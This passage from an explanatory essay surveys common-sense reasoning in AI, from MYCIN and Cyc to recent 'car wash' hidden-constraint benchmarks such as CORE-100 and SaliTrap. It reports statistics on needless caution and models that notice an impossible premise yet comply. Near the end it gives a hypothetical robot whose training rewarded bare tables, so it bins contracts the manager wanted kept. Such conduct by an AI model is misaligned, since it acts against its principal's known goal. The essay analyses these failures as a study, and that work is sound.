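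The scoring is a serious weakness. ChatGPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own. Oka replaced the models' names with numbers, but no human graders checked the scores. Oka describes the answers from the two versions of Phi-3 as superficially identical in content, yet one version scored 28 and the other 19 on the frame problem. Oka suggests that small differences in wording may explain the gap. If so, the scores partly reflect style. The prompt also contains no map, so nobody can check whether a suggested route is the best one.

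The symbol grounding scores are even less informative about the symbol grounding problem. A model can write a consistent story about a warm, soft object using what it has learned from text about the words "warm" and "soft". Such a story does not show whether those words mean anything to the model beyond their relations to other words. The grader also gave points for creativity and style.

Good answers to the library question show that a model can sort a short list of facts by their relevance to a goal, and reconsider when the situation changes, without anyone having written rules about libraries or collapsing buildings. The planners that Dennett criticised could not do this. But the task is much easier than R1's, because the model is given only ten facts and asked directly which of them matter. A test closer to R1's task would hide the collapsing building among hundreds of ordinary facts,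 request only directions, and check whether the route avoided the building.

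## Missing background knowledge and attempts to supply it

A program cannot find a relevant fact that it does not have. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, illustrated this with MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that asked doctors about symptoms and test results and recommended antibiotics for meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. When doctors used it as intended, it scored better than medical students and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists. But if someone told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before then.

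MYCIN could not represent this danger. It could hold information about bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not about doctors, hospitals, illness or death. McCarthy assumed that a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea as well. MYCIN was therefore reasonably safe only with a user who supplied the missing common sense. When someone entered a bacterium it had no record of, it replied "unrecognized response", which at least alerted the doctor to a gap, but it gave no such warning with its advice about cholera.

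### Having facts and using them

Common-sense knowledge covers very different parts of life. The example about medicine below comes from McCarthy, and the others from Lenat (1995), in *CYC*:

| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects | Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table |
| Time | Nobody can remember something that has not happened yet |
| Bodies | People have to be awake to eat |
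| Motives | A patient may refuse foul-tasting medicine unless convinced that it is necessary |
| Institutions | A company cannot hire someone who has not been born |

A system can have such a fact without being able to reason with it. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, part of the same 1984 lecture, McCarthy considers the fact that colliding objects often make a noise. A person can use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to explain why a room is silent. Each of MYCIN's rules paired a pattern with an action, so a rule that records a noise after every collision would serve only one of these purposes.

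For the same reason, adding the fact that cholera kills quickly would not have been enough to correct MYCIN's advice. MYCIN never predicted what would happen to a patient. It would also have needed to reason about two processes at once, because the patient keeps losing fluid while the drug kills the bacteria.

### How Cyc worked

Lenat thought the missing facts were the main obstacle. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, argued that when their specialist knowledge runs out, people cope with surprises by falling back on more general knowledge, which expert systems lacked.

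For example, a medical program might have the rule that if a doctor asks "Do you have x?" and the patient answers yes, the patient has x. This looks sensible to people because they know what interviews are like. The program has only a link between symbols, with nothing about patients who lie or mishear. Lenat and colleagues described how Cyc could work out the exceptions:

1. A person tells Cyc that asking something in an interview is a kind of querying.
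2. Cyc already has a record that querying involves communicating and remembering.
3. It also has a record of what these require. The listener must understand, the speaker must want to communicate, and the memory must be accurate.
4. Cyc negates each requirement. The rule may therefore fail if the patient misunderstood the question, did not want to give the true answer, or remembered wrongly.

This reduces the qualification problem, because a programmer can describe communication once instead of listing exceptions to every rule that involves it. It doesn't remove the problem because, as Lenat and colleagues acknowledged, someone could always analyse an action in more detail and find further ways for it to fail.

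To collect general knowledge, the Cyc team began with a one-volume encyclopedia and wrote down what its writers had assumed readers knew. They also looked at what connects one sentence to the next. Someone who reads that Napoleon died on St Helena and that Wellington was saddened will infer that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. To make the same inferences, Cyc needs general facts, such as that people react only to events they know about and that news of famous people spreads.

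The team planned to treat about 400 very different articles this way. A staff of 10 to 50 people would then add the remaining 30,000 by copying and editing similar entries. At one paragraph per person per day, this would take about 150 person-years. The team assumed that later articles would require fewer new common-sense concepts. In 1985 an average article required dozens, and the team guessed that this would fall to one for every ten articles.

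### What Cyc cost and achieved

By 1995, after about a hundred person-years, the team had written roughly a million general statements by hand. *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) gives a later total of 25 million rules and assertions covering 1.5 million concepts, and *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) puts the effort at 2,000 person-years. These figures do not show that the 1985 guess was wrong, because the project also expanded into specialist subjects. Lenat warned against judging Cyc by the number of statements, because the single rule that different professions rarely overlap can replace a million statements like "surgeons are rarely masons".

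Nearly all of Cyc's statements are defaults, which allow exceptions. For example, people can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts, except during heart surgery. Cyc therefore stores each statement with the contexts in which it holds, and when its rules conflict, it compares the arguments for and against a conclusion. This offers some protection against the unplanned combinations of rules in Valiant's argument, but only if someone has recorded the right contexts.

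Speed was another difficulty. Cyc had a general theorem prover as a last resort, but it timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team turned it off around 2013. By 2023 Cyc relied instead on over 1,100 specialised reasoners, such as one that looks up whether one place is inside another.

The project did produce working applications. One prototype found errors in databases, such as employees recorded as starting work before they were born. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc looked for a chain of biological causes that could explain each statistical link between a genetic mutation and a disease, since many of these links were noise. Such a chain usually implied something else about the patient that researchers could check in the records, for example slightly raised vitamin D. In 2016 MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*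 reported that Cyc's developers considered it ready for practical use.

Outsiders have had little opportunity to measure Cyc's common sense. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) quotes a call for someone to describe and evaluate Cyc systematically, so that researchers would know how much of the problem it had solved. A mailing-list post headed *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine* gives a second-hand account of a visitor named Pratt, who brought a list of questions to an early version and found less than a third of the coverage that Lenat's reports had led him to expect.

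In the essay *Cyc*, Liu estimates Cyc's cost at $200 million and concludes that there is still no evidence of general intelligence, partly because the company behind Cyc was so secretive. Lenat had expected Cyc to start learning for itself by reading, but in a passage that *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes, Liu writes that the breakthrough never came. Cyc's successes give a customer some reason to trust it for similar tasks, but not for everyday reasoning in general.

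### Brachman and Levesque's objection

Brachman and Levesque agree that missing facts were one reason expert systems failed, but they think Cyc addressed only part of the problem. They define common sense as the ability to use everyday knowledge, gained from experience, to achieve ordinary practical goals, so a person may know whether a wheelbarrow weighs more than a grizzly bear and still act foolishly.

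Some writers compare systems like Cyc to calculators. The user chooses the question, supplies the context and decides what to do with the answer, and so provides much of the common sense. In Lenat's demonstrations, for instance, Cyc drew complex conclusions about *Romeo and Juliet* but had no goal of its own that depended on them.

People spend much of the day in routines such as brushing their teeth or driving to work. Brachman and Levesque suggest that people turn to common sense when something unusual happens. A machine would therefore have to notice the unusual event, recall relevant experience, and decide whether a quick answer is good enough or the problem needs more careful thought.

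This is a good explanation of why a large store of facts might not be enough, but Brachman and Levesque do not report a system that does better. They also expect Cyc's knowledge to remain useful. MYCIN lacked the facts about cholera and a way to use them, and it needed both.

### Joining language models to explicit reasoners

Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw language models and Cyc as having roughly opposite strengths. A language model can converse quickly about almost anything, but it may invent a source or contradict itself. Cyc covers less and handles English less well, but it can list every step behind a conclusion and the source of each premise.

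For example, if a parent sees their daughter take her first step, Cyc can infer that the parent is smiling. Its premises include that people love their children, that a first step is an achievement, and that people are happy when someone they love achieves something. Each premise has exceptions, so the argument is strong but not a proof. Still, someone who doubts the conclusion can find the premise they disagree with.

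Lenat and Marcus list 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have. They include explaining its answers, revising beliefs when new information arrives, judging what another person knows, and recognising its own limits. They propose joining the two kinds of system in several ways:

- Cyc could check a language model's answers and reject false ones.
- It could generate millions of obvious statements for training language models, such as that cats can breathe, which people rarely write down.
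- A language model could translate English into Cyc's formal language, so that Cyc could reason about it.

The first proposal depends on the third, because Cyc cannot check a sentence until something has translated it. Lenat and Marcus describe a trial in which GPT-3 translated a question asking whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked plausible, but it had the date touching the object and left out the person. A reasoner could process that translation using only valid steps and still answer the wrong question. Newer models probably translate better, but a combined system cannot be more trustworthy than its translations.

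### Goal-directed common-sense reasoning

Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, propose a simpler, open-source alternative to Cyc's many reasoners. It is a program called s(CASP), which works with defaults and exceptions. They illustrate it with two rules about birds:

flies(X) :- bird(X), not ab(X)

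ab(X) :- penguin(X)

The symbol ":-" means "if", and "ab" is short for "abnormal". The word "not" means the program cannot prove what follows. In words, a bird flies unless it is abnormal, and penguins are abnormal.

Goal-directed reasoning starts from the question and works backwards. To find out whether Tweety flies, the program first confirms that Tweety is a bird. It then tries to prove that Tweety is abnormal, which would require Tweety to be a penguin. It has no record that Tweety is a penguin, so it concludes that Tweety flies. These steps also serve as the explanation for its answer. Many similar programs first write out every rule for every known object, which becomes impractical when the store of knowledge is large. s(CASP) considers only rules that could help answer the question.

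Tudor and colleagues describe existing applications and report no new experiment. In one, a language model translates a customer's requests into logic, and s(CASP) works out what else to ask before recommending a restaurant. Another plans household tasks in a simulated home, often in under a second. Developers have also used s(CASP) to advise doctors on chronic heart failure and in a commercial guide to giving the drug clozapine. The guide is certified under European medical device rules.

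These are useful demonstrations of reasoning that people can inspect, but the medical ones are in narrow fields with expert rules, where MYCIN also did well. Tudor and colleagues added two requirements to the original 16 and judged that s(CASP) fully met 17 of the 18, compared with seven for Cyc and four for deep learning. They did the scoring themselves, and some of it is questionable. Lenat and Marcus wanted a system to distinguish "every Swede has a king", where the king is the same person for everyone, from "every Swede has a mother". Cyc's language can express that distinction, but Tudor and colleagues treated the requirement as the ability to reason with missing information and marked Cyc as failing it.

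They also gave s(CASP) full marks for broad knowledge but concluded that it still needs a large foundation of common-sense knowledge like Cyc's. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) likewise argues that the lack of such resources holds back practical AI, and calls for researchers to build a new one.

### What training on text changed

In the 1980s, Lenat thought that machines could not learn common sense from text until people had written a great deal of it down. He argued that a program already needs everyday knowledge to understand a sentence. One of his examples was "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." Here "they" means the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to use knowledge about police and protests.

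Pairs like this are called Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who used a similar sentence in 1972. In 2012 Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a collection of them as a test of machine intelligence. They wanted sentences that people would find easy but a program could not interpret by counting which words occur together. In a 2016 contest, the best program chose the right referent for 58% of the pronouns, not far above guessing.

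Language models offered a way to do this without handwritten facts. A researcher can replace "they" with "the police" and then with "the demonstrators", and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions. Researchers improved the results by training models further on similar sentences. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan et al., 2022) recounts that several systems exceeded 90% accuracy by 2019. Lenat had been wrong to think that so much handwritten knowledge had to come first.

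But high scores did not prove that the models understood the situations. Some schemas turned out to be solvable by association. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees, so a model can choose "roof" without working out what happened. The schemas were also on the web, so models could have been trained on them.

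Sakaguchi and colleagues responded in 2019 with WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems, after removing many that a program could solve by association. The best models at the time scored between 59% and 79%, depending on how much training they received on such problems, while people scored 94%. That gap also narrowed, and in 2023 OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for short descriptions of everyday activities, GPT-4 scored 95.3%, about as well as people do.

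Current models probably do even better, judging by GPT-6.2 Astra's results on *Humanity's First Exam*, although that exam doesn't test only everyday facts. Together, these results suggest that the best models hold most everyday facts and can usually produce them when asked directly.

### A remaining gap in smaller models

Using a fact when nobody asks for it may be harder. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) tested this with 40 ambiguous Turkish sentences. One was about the bodyguard of a fashion model "who ran away from reporters". In Turkish grammar, either person could be the one who ran away, but everyday knowledge makes the fashion model more likely. Such knowledge favoured the first of the two nouns in half the sentences and the second in the other half. Separate ratings confirmed which reading people found more plausible.

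Karakaş recruited 102 native speakers and excluded 16 who responded unusually fast or slowly on average. The remaining 86 read each sentence and quickly answered a question about who had done the action. Their choices shifted strongly towards the more plausible reading.

To test the language models, Karakaş wrote two short continuations of each sentence, one for each reading, and calculated the average log-probability that each model assigned to the words or word pieces in each continuation. Averaging prevents a continuation from scoring lower just because it is longer. The continuation with the higher average counted as the model's choice. Plausibility had only a weak or unstable effect on these choices, and sometimes shifted them in the wrong direction.

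The three models were a small Turkish GPT-2, a Turkish version of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion at a time. All are far weaker than Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the results are weak evidence about the best current systems. The people and the models also did different tasks. Karakaş did not ask the models who had run away, so they may have had the relevant knowledge without using it to interpret the sentence, as when a model recommends walking to a car wash despite having learned what one is for.

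## When a model has the knowledge but does not apply it

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) lists them as Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. The question spread widely, partly because it is so easy.

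The need to bring the car is a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that determines which answer or action is right. Because of the qualification problem, a person asking for advice cannot list every such condition. Someone who quizzes a model about car washes and gets good answers may wrongly trust it to use the same facts when it gives advice.

### A test of 53 models

*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich) reports a test by Opper, a company that sells access to many language models through one service. Opper asked 53 models the car wash question, and each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 correctly chose "drive". When Opper asked every model ten more times, only five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 33 were never right.

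Some of the wrong answers contained the relevant fact. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, then chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car would still be at home.

Opper also had the polling company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the same question, and 71.5% said drive. Only seven of the 53 models did better. But the people chose between two buttons with little time to think, so haste may explain many of their mistakes. Presumably few of the other 28.5% would go to wash their car without taking it, whereas an agent that books or plans things for a user may act on its first answer.

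Opper has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells tools for adding context to prompts and the article recommends adding context as a remedy. However, it published the data from every run, and anyone can repeat the test.

Perplexity's Sonar model gave the right answer by accident on its first try. It chose driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs, it made the same argument but chose walking every time.

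### Why a right answer can mislead

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Model Says Walk* that even consistently correct answers to the car wash question are ambiguous. A model may answer "drive" because it takes into account that the car must be there, or because it defaults to driving as the safe answer to any question about walking or driving. A tester can distinguish the two by asking about going to the car wash to buy a gift card, which doesn't require the car. Only a model that took the need for the car into account will switch its answer to "walk".

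The questions therefore come in pairs. One version has a hidden constraint, and a small edit removes it in the other. In one pair, the edit changes "couch" to "lamp". A person on foot can carry a lamp but not a couch, so the better choice changes too.

Each question offers a cautious option, which respects the constraint, and a shortcut that looks attractive because it is near, quick or cheap. Let pA be the probability that a model chooses the cautious option when the constraint applies, and pR the probability that it does so when the constraint is absent. The model's selectivity is

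S = pA − pR

Some cases show what this measures:

- A model that always chooses the cautious option scores 1 − 1 = 0, despite being right every time the constraint applies.
- A model that always takes the shortcut scores 0 − 0 = 0.
- A model that is right on both versions every time scores 1 − 0 = 1.
- Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82.
- Human raters scored 0.965 − 0.098, or about 0.87.

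A model's accuracy over both versions is (1 + S)/2. An ordinary test uses only questions with a constraint, so it reports pA instead, which is too high by half the difference between the two error rates. GPT-5.4, for example, was needlessly cautious 30.6% of the time and missed a constraint 8.4% of the time. An ordinary test would report its accuracy as 91.6%, which is 11.1 percentage points higher than its accuracy over both versions, 80.5%.

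Pairs like these are hard to write because a careless edit can change more than the constraint. Li and colleagues started with 141 candidates and had five trained raters judge each version. They kept a pair only if at least four raters agreed on the better option in each version and the edit reversed their choice. This left 100 pairs, called CORE-100, whose two versions never differ in length by more than two words. They fixed each batch of pairs before running any model on it. The human score of 0.87 is somewhat inflated because the raters' agreement was used to select the pairs.

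### Missed constraints and imaginary ones

Li and colleagues tested ten models in July 2026, asking each question seven times. These are some of the results:

| Model | Cautious when the constraint applied | Cautious when it was absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.876 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 18.4% | 0.816 |
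| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.867 |

All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real constraint, so it would have ranked first on an ordinary test. But in 19 pairs it usually chose the cautious option in both versions, and it came fourth on selectivity. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the human raters, and that difference is well within the margin of error.

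Selectivity weights both kinds of error equally, but one may be worse than the other. Hiring a van to collect a lamp wastes money, while walking to collect a couch achieves nothing. A business that mainly wants to avoid missed constraints could reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to a more selective model that occasionally misses one.

The models mostly missed constraints like the one in the car wash question, where an object has to be at the destination. On average, the ten models chose correctly on 73% of these questions, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of constraint. GPT-5.4 scored 47% and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got them all right. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in an earlier, less controlled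 set of 500 prompts, where 14 models averaged 61.5% on questions about an object's presence and between 82% and 93% on the others.

Li and colleagues also tried stating the constraint, for example by adding that the couch is too heavy to carry. In cases where the constraint applied, accuracy rose from about 80% to 97% for Llama 4 Scout and from about 87% to 98% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Adding an irrelevant clause of similar length, such as the couch's colour, made almost no difference. The models could therefore use the constraint once it was stated. This does not settle whether they lacked the fact, because a reminder would also help a model that knew it but failed to use it.

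### How the constraint competes with distance

Li and colleagues also measured how much the constraint influences a decision. They used seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the connection strengths, so researchers can run them and calculate the probability of each possible next word. The researchers asked about a car wash at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked about going to a coffee shop at the same distances. They made the model answer immediately and calculated

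s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

which is positive when the model prefers walking.

If the constraint determined the decision, s would be negative for the car wash at every distance. Instead, a model's scores for the car wash fell with distance much as its scores for the coffee shop did, but were lower by a roughly constant amount. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was typical. At 10 metres it scored 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash, so "walk" was still about 130 times as probable as "drive" for the car wash. It switched to driving at five kilometres for the coffee shop and at two kilometres for the car wash, so it still preferred to walk to a car wash one kilometre away.

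GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models that preferred driving to a car wash 100 metres away, and it did so at every other distance too. But its scores also fell with distance, and it only slightly preferred walking even when the coffee was 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to make it answer "drive". Judged on the original question alone, it would have seemed to reason about the constraint differently from the others.

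The purpose of the trip did affect these models' answers, though usually not enough to outweigh the distance. This differs from Fodor's worry, which was about finding the relevant fact at all. The effect may partly reflect an association between the words "car" and "drive". The models also could not reason before answering, and they were generally weaker than the best commercial ones. In a similar test that varied the price at a shop that could not provide the service needed, five of six models chose the right option at every price.

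In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell whether the constraint applied. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B, both open models. But the strength of this internal signal correlated only weakly with how strongly the model favoured the right answer (about 0.13 and 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

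They then took a model's internal state from a prompt that stated the constraint and inserted it while the model processed the version without the constraint. This moved Qwen3-14B strongly towards the right answer but had no effect on GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but that it does not reach the decision.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The prompts with and without a constraint differed in wording, so the probe may have detected that difference rather than an understanding of what the task required. The inserted state came from a prompt that stated the constraint, so its effect on Qwen3-14B shows that a stated constraint can change the decision, but not that the model had already inferred the constraint itself.

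### Requests that cannot succeed

The car wash question has a right answer among its options. In SaliTrap, a benchmark by Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, the user asks for help with something impossible and supplies many numbers that invite a calculation. These are examples of its four types:

| Type | Request | Why it cannot work |
|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | Plan how to carry 300 kg of sand using an open funnel | The sand runs out of the bottom |
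| Unsuitable environment | Plan a route by compass in a very strong magnetic field | The needle no longer points north |
| Time or biology | Plan how to study this week to raise last week's exam score | The exam is over |
| Rules | Work out the change when paying a supermarket with amusement park tokens | The supermarket does not accept them |

A model avoids the trap if it identifies the problem and declines to produce the plan or calculation. Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on 1,145 items. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding 54.8% of the traps, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight models avoided fewer than 30%, and MiniMax-M2.7 avoided only 8.8%. Models did worse on items with more numbers.

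Wu and colleagues selected the items for their difficulty, so these rates do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. They tried candidate items on four strong models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. If the model that received an item spotted the trap too easily, they had the item rewritten to hide it better. They kept only items that had produced a failure. Few people ask for a transport schedule for a funnel, and most users who asked something similar by mistake would probably use fewer numbers.

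Some models recognised the problem and continued anyway. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, recognised the impossibility and refused on only 27.1% of items. On another 44.0%, it recognised the impossibility early but still produced the plan or calculation. This is a particularly clear case of knowledge not guiding action, because the answer itself contained the objection.

Wu and colleagues then retested four models on the items where they had noticed the trap but complied. In one version, they removed the numbers and the task and asked only whether the central claim was realistic, such as whether an open funnel can hold sand. The models answered 90% to 96.5% of these questions correctly. When the researchers kept the original task and added a hint that its premise might be impossible, three models corrected roughly 90% or more of their answers, but Claude Opus 4.6 corrected only 60%.

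They take this as evidence that the task suppresses knowledge the models already have. For these answers the evidence is convincing but unsurprising, because the models had already mentioned the problem. The re-questioning did not cover answers that never raised an objection. Claude Opus 4.6 gave such answers on 41.1% of items, whereas it noticed the trap early and then complied on only 13.2%. A model that calculates the number of trips with the funnel and never mentions the hole may know that sand falls through it, but the experiment did not test this.

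Plans for agents and robots can have similar gaps. The kitchen benchmark *SIMMER* (2026) includes plans in which a model cuts raw meat and then uses the same board for vegetables without cleaning it, or leaves the oven on after the food is ready. Recipes seldom mention the missing steps because people take them for granted. In *IMBench* (2026), which tests planning for robot arms, models recognised that a robot had to switch from a hook to a gripper but sometimes left the switch out of the plan. But models that understood a constraint in that test could usually turn it into suitable actions.

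### Whether better instructions help

If a model has the knowledge, a reminder to use it might be a simple remedy. Wu and colleagues tried three short instructions on the full benchmark. The best one told the model to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions met the task's real-world requirements, and to stop if they did not. It raised GLM-5.1's avoidance rate from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. They conclude that prompting alone closes much of the gap. The gains are large, but the two models still failed to avoid about 43% and 57% of the traps, respectively.

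But every SaliTrap request is impossible, so an instruction that made a model treat every request as suspect would look like a success. Li and colleagues could detect this problem because their pairs include questions without a constraint. They tried three instructions on GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1: to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps and resources. Only one of the 12 comparisons showed a statistically reliable improvement in selectivity, which rose from 0.84 to 0.88 when DeepSeek R1 was told to break the goal into steps. Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 needlessly cautious in another 4.9% of cases and hardly helped it detect real constraints.

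Their earlier 500 prompts show how an average can hide this. Instructing Llama 4 Scout to list conditions raised the overall share of prompts it answered correctly on all ten tries from 51.2% to 57.8%. But on questions with a hidden constraint, which the instruction was meant to help with, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The overall share rose because the model improved greatly on questions from which the researchers had removed the constraint.

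Grading can also distort the result. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 grading notes that mentioned the original constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to constraint-free questions as wrong. With neutral notes, it made no mistakes on 480 answers. Li, Krishnan and Padman reported that several such instructions made models far more cautious when no constraint applied, but they relied on one language model to grade free-form answers. Grading error may explain part of that finding, since Li and colleagues found small effects for the same kinds of instruction when they read the models' choices directly.

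The two sets of results on prompting may be compatible. Three of the four models in the paired comparison already satisfied more than 90% of the real constraints, so they had little room to improve, while the models on SaliTrap had plenty. A warning probably helps a model that usually overlooks the problem. To find out how often a warned model wrongly refuses, someone would need to add possible requests to SaliTrap, for example by replacing the funnel with a bucket, and count the refusals.

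The wording and order of instructions matter too. Jo, whose study recounts the origin of the car wash question, tested different prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 runs each. Without any added instructions, none of its answers was "drive". Adding facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, raised its success rate to 30%. A framework called STAR, which had it state the situation, task, action and result in that order, raised the rate to 85% without adding any facts. All 17 correct answers described the task as being about the car, while the three wrong ones described it as being about the person.

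This is good evidence that the model did not simply lack information. But the remedy was much less reliable in a realistic setting. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested the framework on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Used alone, the framework produced the right answer in all 100 runs. Inside an interview-coaching product's prompt of more than 60 lines, it did so in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

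Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage a model to give its conclusion before its reasoning. In a separate trial with the product, the model began "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the framework, recognised that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. The explanation fits that example, but Jo did not test it by removing those instructions from the long prompt. Jo also used only one question and did not test Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the framework, so it is unclear how much the framework contributed to the perfect score. Still, a company that adopts such a remedy should test it inside the prompt its product uses.

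*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests models on 100 short puzzles, such as whether to walk or sail to a nearby dock to have a boat repaired. Turning on extended reasoning raised scores only slightly, from 70.7% to 74.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 77.3% to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores on some kinds of puzzle fell with it on, but there were only five puzzles of each kind, so those drops may be due to chance.

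### Newer models

The original question is now a weak test because models can learn the answer from discussion of it. In a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away*, six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all advised taking the car. The new wording offered a choice between walking and "take my car", which makes the point easier to notice, and one model's answer referred to the earlier test. GPT-5.4 got fewer than half of the similar questions in CORE-100 right, so its success in the poll is weak evidence that it can answer such questions reliably.

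Newer models generally do better. On BrainBench, GPT-4o scored 39.7%, 31 points below GPT-5.4. On SaliTrap, the share of traps avoided rose by about ten percentage points from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.7, and by about four from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 are newer still and would probably do better on both benchmarks.

In *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a benchmark of planning tasks in Bengali, GPT-6.1 Sol recognised between 99% and 100% of the requests that could not be met. This is encouraging, but the tasks involve budgets, timed bookings and steps that depend on each other, so a model can probably find many of the conflicts in the request itself. In the car wash question, it has to supply the deciding condition from its own knowledge.

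Success on one kind of hidden constraint may not carry over to another. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most selective model on CORE-100, yet it avoided only 14.4% of the traps in SaliTrap, fewer than the older DeepSeek-R1. CORE-100 offers two labelled options, one of which respects the constraint, while SaliTrap requires a model to reject the request. A company that wants an agent to plan deliveries would learn more by testing it on pairs of delivery requests in which one detail makes the obvious plan impossible than by looking at either score.

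## Failing to infer what people want

The car wash question has a right answer because of how car washes work, but whether the office robot should keep the unsigned contracts depends on what the manager wants.

A robot that bins contracts the manager needed may have failed in any of three ways:

| Failure | What the robot did | What a test would show |
|---|---|---|
| It did not know the goal | It took "clear the table" to mean that everything should go | When asked, it answers that the manager wants the contracts gone |
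| It knew the goal but lacked the skill | It tried to put the contracts on a shelf, and they slid into the bin | It moves a single heavy folder without trouble |
| It knew the goal, but the goal did not guide its actions | Its training had rewarded bare tables, so it threw the contracts away | It answers that the manager wants them kept, and it can move them safely, but it still bins them |

The first robot needs better evidence about the manager, the second needs practice, and the third needs its developers to change what its training rewards. Real cases can fall between the first and third rows. Some models in the car wash experiments could use the deciding fact once someone stated it, but gave no sign of considering it when they answered the original question.

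### Updating on evidence about a goal

Bayes' rule is a standard way to infer a goal from evidence:

P(goal | evidence) = P(evidence | goal) × P(goal) / P(evidence)

The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal, then raises the probability of the goals that make the evidence likely. Suppose it considers only two goals the manager might have, keeping the contracts and throwing them away.

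1. From its experience of offices, the robot gives "keep" a probability of 0.7 and "throw away" 0.3.
2. The manager says "clear the table". People say this about equally often in both cases, so the probabilities stay the same.
3. The robot sees that the contracts are in a neat pile with a pen on top. It estimates the chance of this at 0.6 if the manager wants them kept and 0.1 if not.
4. It multiplies, which gives 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for "keep" and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for "throw away". Dividing each by their total of 0.45 gives about 0.93 and 0.07.

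The pen was better evidence than the instruction. But the result is only as good as the estimates of 0.6 and 0.1, which depend on common-sense knowledge about how people treat papers they need.

A person's behaviour is often good evidence too. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act so as to maximise a numerical reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that would explain someone's behaviour. Many versions assume that people choose well apart from random errors, with the probability of each option proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If filing a contract is worth three points more to the manager than binning it, the manager would file about 20 contracts for every one they bin. A robot that sees roughly that ratio can infer the three-point difference.

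### Goals and mistakes that explain the same behaviour

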